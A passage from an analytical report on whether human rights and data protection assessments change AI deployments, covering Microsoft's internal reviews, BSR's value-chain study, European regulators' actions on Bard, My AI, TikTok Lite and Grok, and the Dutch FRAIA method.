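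Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025) discusses this HRIA together with another that covered the company's whole business. Microsoft says the two assessments confirmed that its policies were aimed at the most serious risks, and sharpened its focus on stronger governance, tailored training and more contact with outside groups. These are company-wide aims, and Microsoft doesn't connect them with a named product or a decision to release one, so on this account the outcome is "promised only".

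Some of Microsoft's later changes do relate to the subject of the HRIA. In 2024 and 2025 the company issued guidance on multimodal systems, chatbots that remember earlier conversations, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). In 2025 it also started a programme to advise teams on capabilities that its formal policies didn't yet cover. Then it rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for AI products, with help from more than 80 employees.

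The assessment and Microsoft's new rulebook both cover agents, but that is weak evidence that the assessment influenced the rulebook. Nearly every large AI developer was thinking about agents by then, and Microsoft attributes the rulebook to changes in its AI business and in the technology.

There is a stronger case that the 2018 HRIA affected products, though only indirectly. Microsoft calls it "foundational" to the responsible AI programme it set up a year later, which still reviews products. A possible effect on human rights is one of the triggers for a review. If the assessors helped to add that trigger, they have influenced many releases they never saw. This is plausible, but it rests on Microsoft's account of its own history.

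### BSR's assessment of the value chain

BSR's study divides the generative AI value chain, meaning those who help to make or use a product, into five groups: data suppliers, developers of the underlying models, "downstream" developers who build products on those models, deployers who offer the products to users, and the users themselves. It leaves out hardware suppliers. The assessors drew on published research, interviews across the industry and the private product assessments that BSR had done over the previous two years.

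They examined six groups of risks:

- discrimination
- access to information
- privacy
- economic, social and cultural rights
- bodily integrity
- freedom of thought and opinion.

For each group, they considered how the actions or omissions of different companies might be connected to the harm.

BSR's central advice to these companies is to work together, because few of them can fix a problem alone. Stopping a chatbot from producing hate speech, for example, may require one company to remove hateful material from the training data, another to retrain the model, and a third to change the filters in the finished app. BSR wants companies to set up ways to communicate about such problems. If several of them owe a victim a remedy, one should be the single point of contact, so that they can't keep blaming one another.

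It also advises model developers to put pressure on their data suppliers before training starts, when they have considerable leverage as customers. Retraining a model is expensive, so a developer that discovers private information in its training data after training has a strong reason to leave the model as it is.

BSR is more cautious about what a model developer can do later on. It warns that comprehensive model-level safeguards may be impossible or inappropriate, since the developer probably doesn't know yet what people will use the model for. Companies closer to a particular use can see the risks better, but many are small and lack the money or technical skill to respond. This makes it hard for an assessment to decide a release, because assessors who study the model before launch know too little about its uses, and by the time those uses are clear, the model may be inside many other companies'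 products.

BSR makes one set of recommendations for each type of company and another for the whole industry, but none for individual users. It mentions products such as ChatGPT only as examples. No company commissioned the study to decide whether to launch a product, so there is no deployment to rate on the five-level scale.

### How Microsoft reviews releases

One of Microsoft's two main kinds of pre-release review covers generative AI products and features in general. Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* describes how the company centralized the evaluation and approval of releases when it began adding its Copilot assistant to its products. Employees now answer a short set of factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that fit the risk. This resembles the questionnaire Meta planned for its product changes, although Microsoft says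 it has added quality checks on the results.

The other is the Sensitive Uses programme, which the company's Office of Responsible AI manages. A review is required when Microsoft employees help to develop or deploy an AI system and its foreseeable use, or misuse, could do any of three things:

| Trigger | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|
| Seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life | A system that decides who gets priority for healthcare |
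| Cause significant physical or psychological injury | A system that gives safety alerts in a factory |
| Restrict or undermine someone's human rights | Cameras with image analysis in public places, which could deter people from assembling |

The triggers are broad and include foreseeable misuse, so a product team can't avoid a review by saying it means no harm. But the process still depends on employees recognizing and reporting sensitive cases. Foley Hoag had criticized Microsoft's reliance on front-line staff to report human rights problems.

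Microsoft's description of the programme doesn't identify who makes the final decision when a product team disagrees with the reviewers. The Office of Responsible AI gives the product team guidance, and experts can add requirements based on company policy. If a case needs safeguards, Microsoft's human rights specialists "may also review the matter", so they may not see every case that involves human rights. A council of senior executives, led by Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sits above them and holds oversight meetings every quarter.

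The office can set some limits in advance. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a disclosure published by the OECD, distinguishes sensitive uses from "restricted uses", for which the office sets specific limits on development or deployment. A third category, "unsupported uses", covers uses that a system wasn't designed or tested for, or that Microsoft recommends customers avoid.

Microsoft has published figures for how many cases it handles:

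| Review | Period | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI releases | July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 |
| Sensitive uses | July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 |
| Sensitive uses | Since 2019 | More than 1,900 |

Of the 450 recent sensitive cases, more than 30% involved agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers. About a fifth of those custom products were for healthcare and life sciences. Microsoft breaks the totals down by technology and industry but not by outcome, so readers can't tell how many cases, if any, the reviewers refused.

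Some limits on products are public, whether or not an HRIA led to them. Microsoft lets only approved customers use Custom Neural Voice, which generates artificial speech, and bars them from using it to impersonate politicians in a way that could mislead the public. It also requires approval before a customer can fully adjust the safety filters on the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. Both products are "restricted" on the scale. Microsoft presents these limits as part of its risk management and doesn't attribute them to an HRIA.

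### Safety reports and rights assessments

Developers typically test a model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it and report some of the results, often in a document called a model card or system card. These tests can change a release, but they cover only part of what a human rights assessment would.

The development team for Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-2, launched in spring 2026, concentrated on explicit violence, nudity and child safety. Rights assessors would presumably have considered these too, but BSR's approach would also have led them to ask about two groups that even a perfect nudity filter would not protect: people whose personal information was in the training data, and illustrators who might lose work.

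The two approaches also treat scale differently. Microsoft's separate framework for its most capable models covers threats to national security and large-scale dangers to the public. Rights assessors also look for severe harms to a few people, such as the forty union organisers in the Shortlist example, which a test for biological weapons would not detect.

Microsoft's work on AI risks also differs from a human rights assessment in whom it consults. In the year to June 2026, the company worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on the most serious ones, such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the American and British government institutes that test AI. These organizations are experts in getting a system to do things it shouldn't. Rights assessors instead seek out the people the system might harm, or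 groups that represent them, and ask about their concerns.

Safety testing and human rights assessment overlap in places. Microsoft has held workshops with teenagers about AI companions, and its tests include how fairly a model represents different people. Engineers can also repeat a safety test on the next version and see whether the score has improved, an advantage that rights assessors lack. BSR regards the two approaches as complementary, but argues that many companies' AI governance leaves human rights out or includes them inadequately. BSR sells human rights assessments, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the image generator example suggests that it's right about the gap.

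### The arguments over internal review

The companies' best argument for quicker reviews is that a full HRIA takes too long. Microsoft's figures work out to about 48 generative AI reviews a week, plus roughly nine sensitive cases, while Foley Hoag's study of a single part of the business took 13 months. Nobody could do a full HRIA of every new feature, and most features probably don't need one.

Internal reviewers are also close to the engineers, so they can advise a team while it is still designing a product, when changes are easier to make. Microsoft says it brings its experts in early for this reason. Internal reviewers can also look at test results that an outsider might have to request, and they can check the product again after an update, whereas a consultant's report describes the version that existed at the time.

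Confidentiality is a weaker argument, and it doesn't justify having no outside assessor. BSR has assessed several generative AI products without publishing the results, so an outside assessor can evidently keep a secret. A company understandably doesn't want competitors to read about an unreleased product, and that may justify delaying publication or removing some details.

Critics object that Microsoft is judging its own work. Its outside testers examine how a model behaves but have no veto over its release. Critics such as IPJC also cite Microsoft's failure to find the Israeli military's surveillance archive before The Guardian did. That case is only indirect evidence about the Sensitive Uses programme, because it concerned a customer's use of cloud services rather than the release of a generative product.

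The other complaint is that Microsoft publishes descriptions of its procedures instead of evidence that they work. In 2024 Open MIC acknowledged that the company's first Responsible AI Transparency Report had made it more open. But Open MIC found that the report didn't adequately assess the risks from AI-generated misinformation or how well Microsoft's remedies worked, as investors had asked. The investors filed their proposal again, along with similar ones at Meta and Alphabet. Some of this concern has reached mainstream investors. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large shareholders on how to vote, supported the 2025 proposal on Microsoft's due diligence, according to GeekWire.

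The critics are right that the outcomes are missing. Microsoft could publish how many sensitive cases its reviewers refused, restricted or changed without naming the products. A low number of refusals wouldn't prove that the reviews were weak, because teams may drop bad ideas before submitting them or fix a product until it passes. Microsoft has already acknowledged refusals in another setting. In a footnote to its June 2026 account of the Israeli case, it disclosed that it had given Israel emergency help in finding hostages after the October 2023 attacks, approving some of the government's requests and denying others, but it didn't say how many.

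## Launches held up when European regulators asked for an assessment

Unlike internal reviewers, European regulators don't work for the company whose products they judge, and two laws let them demand a risk assessment and act if it is missing or inadequate. They have used these laws on the chatbots Bard, from Google, and My AI, from Snapchat, and on Grok, the AI system built into the social network X. They also used one on a TikTok rewards programme, which isn't an AI product but is the clearest example of how the power works. Google postponed its launch of Bard for about a month, and TikTok withdrew its programme permanently. My AI and Grok were already in use when the regulators intervened, and stayed in use. No regulator in these cases stopped a product because of a danger that an assessment had revealed.

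### What the two laws allow

The older law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has nearly identical EU and UK versions. Under Article 35, a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must describe what the organisation will do with the data, assess whether that is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out the safeguards. In its ruling on My AI, *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says these rights include those in the European Convention on Human Rights. A thorough DPIA can therefore cover some of the same harms as an HRIA.

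If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator. The regulator has up to eight weeks to reply, or fourteen in a complex case, and can advise changes or forbid the processing. But the organisation rates the risk itself, so a team that rates it as medium doesn't have to consult the regulator.

If a DPIA is missing or poor, a regulator can also order the organisation to stop using the data until the DPIA is done properly. An order covering users' messages would stop a chatbot from running, because it can't work without processing them. In the EU, the regulator can also impose a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

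The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law whose strictest rules cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these companies to assess "systemic" risks every year, including illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, and to reduce them. They must also assess these risks before launching any new function that is likely to have a critical impact on them. According to *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), they must send the assessment report to the European Commission before the launch. The Commission doesn't have to approve the report, so a company can launch once it has sent it.

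If the European Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and then order interim measures, such as suspending a feature, while it investigates. It can also make a company's promises legally binding, or find the company in breach and fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Its list of enforcement actions includes fines of €120 million for X in December 2025, €200 million for the shopping site Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for Temu's competitor AliExpress in July 2026.

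### Google Bard, 2023

Bard was Google's first public chatbot, later renamed Gemini. In June 2023 Google told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its main data protection regulator in the EU, that it intended to launch Bard in the EU within days. Deputy commissioner Graham Doyle responded publicly that the DPC had received neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), Silicon Republic reported. Google paused the rollout and said it was talking to regulators, according to *Google delays Bard AI tool rollout in EU* (Clark, 13 June 2023).

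Doyle described missing documents and a continuing examination, not an order, though Coinspeaker's *Google Postpones Launch of Bard Chatbot in EU Over Privacy Concerns* referred to a ban and Engadget's *Google forced to delay Bard AI's EU launch over privacy concerns* used the word "forced". The DPC apparently didn't need an order, because Google had no good way to launch that week after its regulator had said publicly that it hadn't seen the paperwork.

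Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, about four weeks later than planned. A DPC spokesperson said that Google had made several changes first, particularly to transparency and user controls. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023), users could now find out how Google used their data and opt out of some of those uses.

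On the five-level scale, Bard was "restricted" for those four weeks, because Google held it back only in Europe, and the version it then released was "modified". The missing DPIA almost certainly caused the delay. Google had planned to launch that week and dropped the plan when the DPC objected, and no other explanation fits the timing nearly as well. The changes to the product are harder to explain because the DPIA isn't public. The new controls could have come from that assessment, from talks with the DPC, or from work Google had already planned.

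Google launched Bard in the UK in March 2023, under almost the same law. British users had been using the chatbot for nearly three months when the ICO wrote to Google on 15 June, two days after the news of the Irish delay, asking for copies of any DPIAs for Bard or PaLM 2, the language model it ran on. The Irish regulator had more leverage because Google hadn't launched Bard in Ireland yet.

The DPC let the chatbot launch in the EU without settling whether Google had properly assessed the model behind it, PaLM 2. In September 2024, fourteen months after the launch, it opened a formal inquiry to establish whether Google should have done a DPIA before using Europeans' personal data to develop the model and, if so, whether it had done one (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

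### Snapchat's My AI, 2023 to 2024

My AI is a chatbot inside Snapchat that uses OpenAI's technology. Snap, which owns Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February. Snap's first DPIA for the chatbot was dated three days earlier. In March, Snap asked the ICO for a meeting, which took place on 20 April, the day after Snap released the chatbot to every Snapchat user in the UK. Before that general release, about 35% of My AI's daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17.

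The ICO asked Snap for the DPIA. Snap replied that the DPIA was a "live document" and that the company was "not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO then used its legal power to demand every version, and by 5 June it had four complete ones. On 6 October it issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, but the ICO (2023) warned at the time that nobody should conclude that Snap had broken the law. If the ICO had confirmed the notice, Snap would have had to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had approved a better DPIA in writing.

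Snap sent a fifth version of its DPIA on 22 November, when My AI had been running for almost nine months. On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that this version met the requirements of Article 35 and dropped the proposed order.

#### The risk that Snap recorded as "high"

In the first four versions of its assessment, Snap rated the risk to users aged 13 to 17 as high even after safeguards, and marked that risk as "accepted". If this was its real view, Article 36 required it to consult the ICO before launching, which it hadn't done. Snap said the rating was a recording error that nobody noticed as it carried over into the next three versions. According to a senior executive's witness statement, staff had concluded in meetings just before the launch that the remaining risk was medium.

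The ICO accepted this, but noted inconsistencies in Snap's account and that a supposedly rigorous process had repeated an important error four times. Either explanation is bad for the consultation duty. Either Snap's account was true and the people responsible for the launch hadn't read the line about children carefully, or it was false and a company can avoid the consequences of recording a high risk by changing the word afterwards.

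#### What changed in the document and in the app

The app changed far less than Snap's DPIA, which became much more detailed in its fifth version. Earlier versions gave one-word risk ratings without reasons. In the fifth, Snap examined seven general risks, explained its rating for each, and described safeguards it had considered and rejected.

| ICO's provisional objection | Change in the fifth DPIA | Change in the app |
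|---|---|---|
| No extra safeguards for teenagers | Lists several, and checks My AI against 15 principles for children's services | Parents can switch My AI off for their child |
| Snap had removed a warning against sharing sensitive information from the opening notice | Counts the notice as a safeguard | Revised notice in December 2023 |
| No assessment of advertising to teenagers | Rates the risk before and after safeguards | None identified |
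| No account of how a chatbot differs from a search engine | Compares the two | None identified |
| No explanation of the policies said to prevent tracking of conversations | Describes limits on access and storage | None identified |

The ICO influenced the revised notice more than any other change. It had objected to the missing warning, and Snap released a new notice on iPhones ten weeks later and on Android a few days after that. The parental switch matters more, since it lets a family remove the chatbot from a teenager's account, but its link to the ICO is weaker. Snap told the ICO about the switch in February 2024, and the decision doesn't indicate that the ICO had asked for it. Some safeguards in the DPIA predated the preliminary notice. For example, Snap was already telling OpenAI's system whether a user was under 18 by July 2023.

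The outcome is "modified", because the switch and the notice are safeguards that an outsider can see. The threat of an order probably influenced Snap more than anything it learned from the assessment, since its earlier DPIAs hadn't led it to restore the warning. The ICO (2024) called its investigation a "warning shot for industry". Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons cautioned against treating the decision as "nothing to see here", and credited Snap's engagement with the regulator for the result. This is sensible advice to companies, but it also shows how much of the case was about documentation.

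The ICO mostly asked whether Snap had considered each subject, not whether it had reached the right answer. For instance, Snap concluded that people would be more cautious about what they told My AI than what they typed into older services. That seems doubtful for a chatbot that Snap described internally as an "AI best friend", but the ICO made no finding on it. The ICO also did not decide whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data or kept it too long. The legal standard is fairly lenient. In a 2019 case about police facial recognition, which the ICO cites, the High Court held that a DPIA fails if its starting point is demonstrably false or the work is "clearly lacking".

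### TikTok Lite, 2024

TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that uses less data, launched in France and Spain with a rewards programme. According to Newsday, users earned points for following creators, liking videos or inviting friends, and could exchange them for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins for tipping creators. The programme did not need AI, but the case is relevant to AI products because the same DSA rule applies to any new function with a critical impact, including a chatbot or an image generator.

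The Commission worried that the rewards would encourage addictive behaviour, especially in children. It moved quickly:

- On 17 April 2024 it gave TikTok 24 hours to provide its risk assessment for TikTok Lite. TikTok missed the deadline, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*.
- On 22 April it opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the programme.
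- On 24 April TikTok suspended the programme itself.
- On 5 August the Commission made two promises from TikTok binding: to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal.

The case was the first formal proceeding the Commission had closed under the DSA, and it took 105 days, Tech Monitor reported. TikTok confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it had withdrawn the rewards. It did not concede a breach, and the Commission never had to prove that the rewards were addictive.

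The outcome is "blocked or withdrawn". TikTok's failure to assess the programme before launch gave the Commission a simple legal case, and the threat of suspension made the case urgent. The contents of an assessment had no visible effect on the outcome. TikTok also gave up relatively little, because the rewards ran in two countries and were separate from the main app, so it could end them without changing how TikTok itself worked. A company would presumably fight harder for a product at the centre of its business.

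### Grok on X, 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, which the social network X has been adding to its service since 2024. Users can ask it to write text, make images or explain other people's posts. In late 2025 and early 2026, many people used it to undress women and children in real photographs, and X published the results. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 sexual images of children, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*, a report by the research group AI Forensics on 5 January 2026, based on about 50,000 requests to Grok, added to the pressure on regulators.

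The Commission had already asked for information about Grok in September 2025, including about antisemitic posts the chatbot had produced that summer. In January it ordered X to keep all its data about Grok.

#### What X restricted

Within a day of that order, X limited image generation to paying subscribers, without saying whether it was responding to European criticism. The Commission answered that this "doesn't change our fundamental issue", because it didn't want to see such images from anyone (Agence Europe, *X's restricting Grok AI to paying users "doesn't change" fundamental issue*). Later that month there were reports that Musk would also stop Grok from creating some kinds of image (Crowdfund Insider, *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions*, 2026).

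Limiting the function to subscribers counts as "restricted" because fewer people could use it. It was a strange response to the problem, though, since anyone willing to pay could still make abusive images.

There is no sign that X had done an assessment, so its decision can't be credited to one. The timing suggests that the Commission's order contributed, but the order to preserve data didn't require X to change its product. Public anger peaked that week, and X had reasons to respond to it anywhere in the world, so publicity was probably at least as important.

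#### What the Commission is investigating

On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental health. It is also checking whether X sent it a risk report before deploying functions with a critical impact, a duty TikTok had neglected. Opening a case doesn't prejudge the result, according to the full announcement reprinted by IT-Online, which cites Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the DSA.

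The Commission also extended an older investigation of X's recommender system, the software that ranks posts, because X had announced a switch to one based on Grok. If X had to submit a report on that change, this part of the case would concern AI ranking rather than image generation.

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk assessments X has published mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" that X's controls were managing. Vergnolle argues that the assessments needed to cover Grok because each version of it is either part of X or a related system. X might respond that Grok is a separate service from another company. Vergnolle's argument is persuasive for the functions inside X, where a user could reply to a photograph and have Grok post an altered version in the same conversation, but the Commission hasn't ruled on it.

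#### The position in December 2026

More than ten months later, the Grok investigation was still open. On 3 December Vergnolle urged the Commission to use it to define which services a platform must assess. The Commission's enforcement list, updated on 24 July, shows no preliminary findings or interim measures on Grok. It does include an "action plan" from X that the Commission accepted on 15 July, but dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026, in German) reported that the plan followed the €120 million fine. That fine concerned X's blue checkmarks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data.

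As with TikTok Lite, the Commission suspected that X had launched something without the required report, but TikTok suspended its rewards two days after the proceedings began. There are several possible reasons for the difference. In January the Commission said it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service", and X's early restrictions may have removed the most urgent reason to do so, even though the Commission had called the first restriction insufficient. Grok had also been part of X for about two years, and the Commission has to establish which of its many functions needed a report.

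Politics may have slowed the case too. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to the earlier fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission said it was ready to defend its decision. Vergnolle also describes intense American pressure on European regulators to enforce the DSA less, though nothing shows that this has delayed the Grok investigation. She questions whether the EU AI Act's separate ban on AI "nudification" tools, which began to apply in December, was needed when the Commission had yet to finish enforcing an existing rule.

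### Missing reports and poor ones

The Commission can easily prove that a report is missing, but it takes much longer to show that a company did an assessment badly.

The TikTok feed is the best example involving AI. It learns from what people watch and recommends similar videos, which can lead someone who is already unhappy to a long series about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission began investigating this "rabbit hole" effect in February 2024, two months before it learned about the TikTok Lite rewards. In November 2026, it announced preliminary findings that TikTok had failed to assess properly how the design of its recommender system could create or worsen the risk, and that its safeguards were inadequate (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

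On 3 December the Commission made a similar criticism of Meta over fraudulent advertisements, some of which use AI to impersonate public figures. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Meta for misjudging how severe and how likely the harm was. The problem remained largely unchanged through four annual assessments, although Meta had identified it. The Commission suggested remedies, including checks on who pays for an advertisement and better tools for reporting scams.

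In these two cases the Commission is judging the substance of the companies' assessments, which the ICO largely avoided doing with Snap. If the Commission confirms its findings, TikTok and Meta may have to change products that hundreds of millions of people use. But both investigations took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings, which don't require either company to change anything. A company that wants to launch on time therefore has a strong reason to send the Commission some kind of report, but less reason to make it a good one.

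The same rules will soon apply more directly to AI companies. Around the beginning of September 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as large enough for the DSA's extra duties, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. OpenAI will have to assess the chatbot's risks every year and report to the Commission before adding any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

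## Dutch public bodies: fifteen assessed algorithms and Amsterdam's welfare model

The Netherlands probably has the richest public evidence of what happens when government bodies assess their own algorithms. Dutch public bodies have had a standard method since 2021, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch). The government has paid for two studies of how organisations use it, but neither reports how many algorithms a FRAIA stopped or changed. The government also runs a public register of algorithms. Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, along with data on how it had judged real applicants. The city later cancelled Smart Check because of a live trial, which it apparently began after completing a FRAIA.

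### The childcare benefits scandal

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents claiming childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and in 2021 the government resigned, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

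Dutch cities nevertheless kept using algorithms to predict who might commit welfare fraud. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reported that the authorities kept nearly all of these systems from journalists, citing privacy and intellectual property. Rotterdam, the exception, agreed to share the outline of its model and accidentally included the training data, which helped Lighthouse show that the model was biased against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers. Rotterdam no longer uses the model.

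### How the FRAIA works

Researchers at Utrecht University developed the FRAIA for the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations in 2021. The ministry's English version is *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022). The FRAIA covers simple decision rules as well as AI. A team that includes a project leader, a lawyer, a data scientist and someone who knows the policy area discusses a long list of questions and records the answers. A citizens' panel or interest group can join for some questions, but this is optional.

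The questions come in four parts. Suppose a city wants software to choose which welfare applications need a closer look. In part 1 ("why"), the team defines the problem, the goal and the legal basis. In part 2 ("what"), it examines the data and then the algorithm, including their accuracy and possible bias. Part 3 ("how") covers how the city uses the output, such as whether a caseworker can overrule it and what the city will tell applicants.

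In Part 4, the team identifies the fundamental rights that the software would affect, checks whether a specific law already settles the matter, and judges how serious the interference would be. It then considers whether the software would achieve its goal, whether something less harmful would work as well, and whether the benefits justify the remaining harm. If they don't, the team should add safeguards or look for alternatives and answer the questions again.

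The team can also conclude that the city should not use the software. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) says that an organisation has reason to revise or abandon an algorithm if the FRAIA shows that the algorithm is unnecessary or that its effect on rights is disproportionate. A favourable result doesn't automatically mean the organisation should go ahead.

The FRAIA has been voluntary, and no outside body has to approve its result. In 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives asked the government to make the assessment compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. In a later letter to the Senate, the ministry still only recommended the FRAIA, although it was exploring ways to make a rights assessment more binding for certain algorithms.

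### The fifteen projects

The ministry commissioned Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of government technology specialists, to guide public bodies through the FRAIA. Straatman and colleagues date the projects to 2023, but the Dutch government's page *FRAIA in action* (2024) dates them to autumn 2023 and spring 2024.

The organisers first invited only municipalities. Too few applied, so they opened the scheme to other organisations and still struggled to fill the places. Eight of the final projects were in seven municipalities and two were in provinces. The others were at the tax authority, the military police, the Education Inspectorate, the digital services agency Logius and the Open State Foundation.

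All of them had volunteered. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the feedback more positive and that it reduced the chance of anyone testing a very risky or controversial algorithm. The sample therefore probably favoured less problematic algorithms and organisations that were open to criticism.

Almost all the organisations chose to assess an algorithm that they had already developed or were already using, to check whether they had dealt with the risks. As with Meta's ranking and moderation systems, assessing it this late made it harder to drop the algorithm altogether.

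The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, with four hours for the first three parts and one for fundamental rights. Short meetings before and after added another hour. Between three and twenty people attended each session. Many groups finished comfortably, but several ran out of time. The Rijks ICT Gilde told applicants in advance that they would not complete a full, in-depth FRAIA or get a final verdict on their algorithm during the project. One hour is very little time to decide whether an interference with people's rights is justified, especially if the team needs to look up the law.

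Participants mostly liked the process. Those who came as sceptics were "always positively surprised", and many valued hearing how colleagues in other jobs had made decisions about the algorithm. But they also found the FRAIA slow and repetitive, and often couldn't tell when an answer was good enough. Some outside developers complained about the time it took, which they would have to charge to the client. Another concern was that organisations would treat the FRAIA as a formality and write whatever answers were required.

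### The missing count

Straatman and colleagues don't report how many of the fifteen algorithms the organisations stopped, changed or left as they were. Their job was to promote the FRAIA and collect feedback on it, not to measure its effects. They collected it at the end of the sessions or in an online meeting afterwards, probably too soon for many changes to have happened. Utrecht's facilitators also did not, in principle, have access to the completed documents.

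The assessments may have affected some projects. In some cases the discussion revealed ethical problems serious enough that the team had to take the algorithm back to the people responsible for it. One participant said that the FRAIA had brought "things to light that an organisation needs to take action on". But the study doesn't record what anyone decided.

On the five-level scale, all fifteen projects would count as "no change found". But the study would look much the same whether zero or five algorithms had been cancelled, so it can't show whether FRAIAs change deployments. The participants' enthusiasm doesn't show this either, because a team can enjoy a discussion and learn from it without changing anything.

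Some organisations in the study had not decided beforehand what the FRAIA was for, and didn't know who would receive it or whether it would feed into a decision to go ahead. This is one reason to doubt that many algorithms changed. In an interview that the Government of the Netherlands published as *FRAIA in Action*, Straatman said the FRAIA often remained a "one-off exercise". She praised Rotterdam as an exception. The city screens every algorithm to see whether it needs a FRAIA, and someone must sign off on the results and answer for them.

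The peer-reviewed article *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst, 2025) draws on the same fifteen projects to advise other organisations on running a FRAIA, and calls for an informal community in which they can share experience. It makes the lessons easier to use but doesn't independently confirm them, because its authors work for the university group that helped to run the projects.

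### Ten completed assessments

Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), from the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, later examined ten completed FRAIAs for the Interior Ministry and interviewed the organisations that had produced them. The ministry had invited dozens of organisations to take part, but only five sent documents, on condition of anonymity. Those five were presumably among the more confident organisations.

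Even so, only four of the ten FRAIAs were of high quality. The other six contained many incomplete or barely relevant answers.

| Part of the FRAIA | Questions | Incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why | 8 | 27% |
| 2. What | 23 | 39% |
| 3. How | 19 | 18% |
| 4. Fundamental rights | 7 | 35% |

The weaknesses in part 4 matter most here. Organisations often didn't show that the algorithm was necessary, because they hadn't looked into alternatives or safeguards. Many judged the effects from their own point of view rather than that of the people affected. In three of the ten FRAIAs, it wasn't clear what problem the algorithm was meant to solve, so the organisation had no sound basis for concluding that the benefits outweighed the harm.

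The same organisations supplied six privacy assessments, including DPIAs, and all were reasonably good or better. An organisation could do a careful privacy assessment and a hasty FRAIA for the same algorithm. One likely reason is that organisations have had more practice with privacy law and can get guidance from the data protection authorities. Hardly any of them employed a human rights lawyer, and there was little guidance on what a good answer in part 4 of the FRAIA looks like.

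Blijden and colleagues also found that completing a FRAIA took from one week to eighteen months, and that its link to decisions was often unclear. Some staff didn't know whom the document was for or how its conclusions should affect what happened next. People who assessed an algorithm already in use felt they were catching up on overdue maintenance. The organisations said a FRAIA had more influence while an algorithm was still in development.

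The researchers had planned to ask each organisation whether it had ever done a FRAIA and then concluded that it couldn't use the algorithm, which is almost exactly what the earlier study had left out. The question is in the interview list at the back of their report, but the findings don't include an answer. Confidentiality may explain this, since describing a cancelled project could easily identify one of only five organisations. The gap is still unfortunate, because the government commissioned the study to find out how the FRAIA works in practice.

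### The February 2026 revision

The ministry published a new version of the FRAIA in February 2026. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) describes it as simpler and aligned with Article 27 of the EU AI Act. The questions now fill 52 pages instead of 99, with the explanations in a separate document. Blijden and colleagues finished their draft before the new version appeared, so their criticisms apply to the old one.

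The revised *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer guidance on when to stop. The team classifies the interference with a right as serious, medium or light. A serious interference is acceptable only if the algorithm is likely to be very effective and no other measure would do. For a light one, a small improvement may be enough. At two points, part 4 instructs the team to stop and go "back to the drawing board" if it can't call the algorithm reasonable.

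In a new fifth part, the team uses the answers to list the interests that the algorithm would serve and those it would harm. It then advises whether to use the algorithm and under what conditions. A senior official or politician makes the decision, and must consciously accept or reject any risks that would remain. Gerards and colleagues concede that nobody can weigh things as different as privacy and cost savings entirely rationally.

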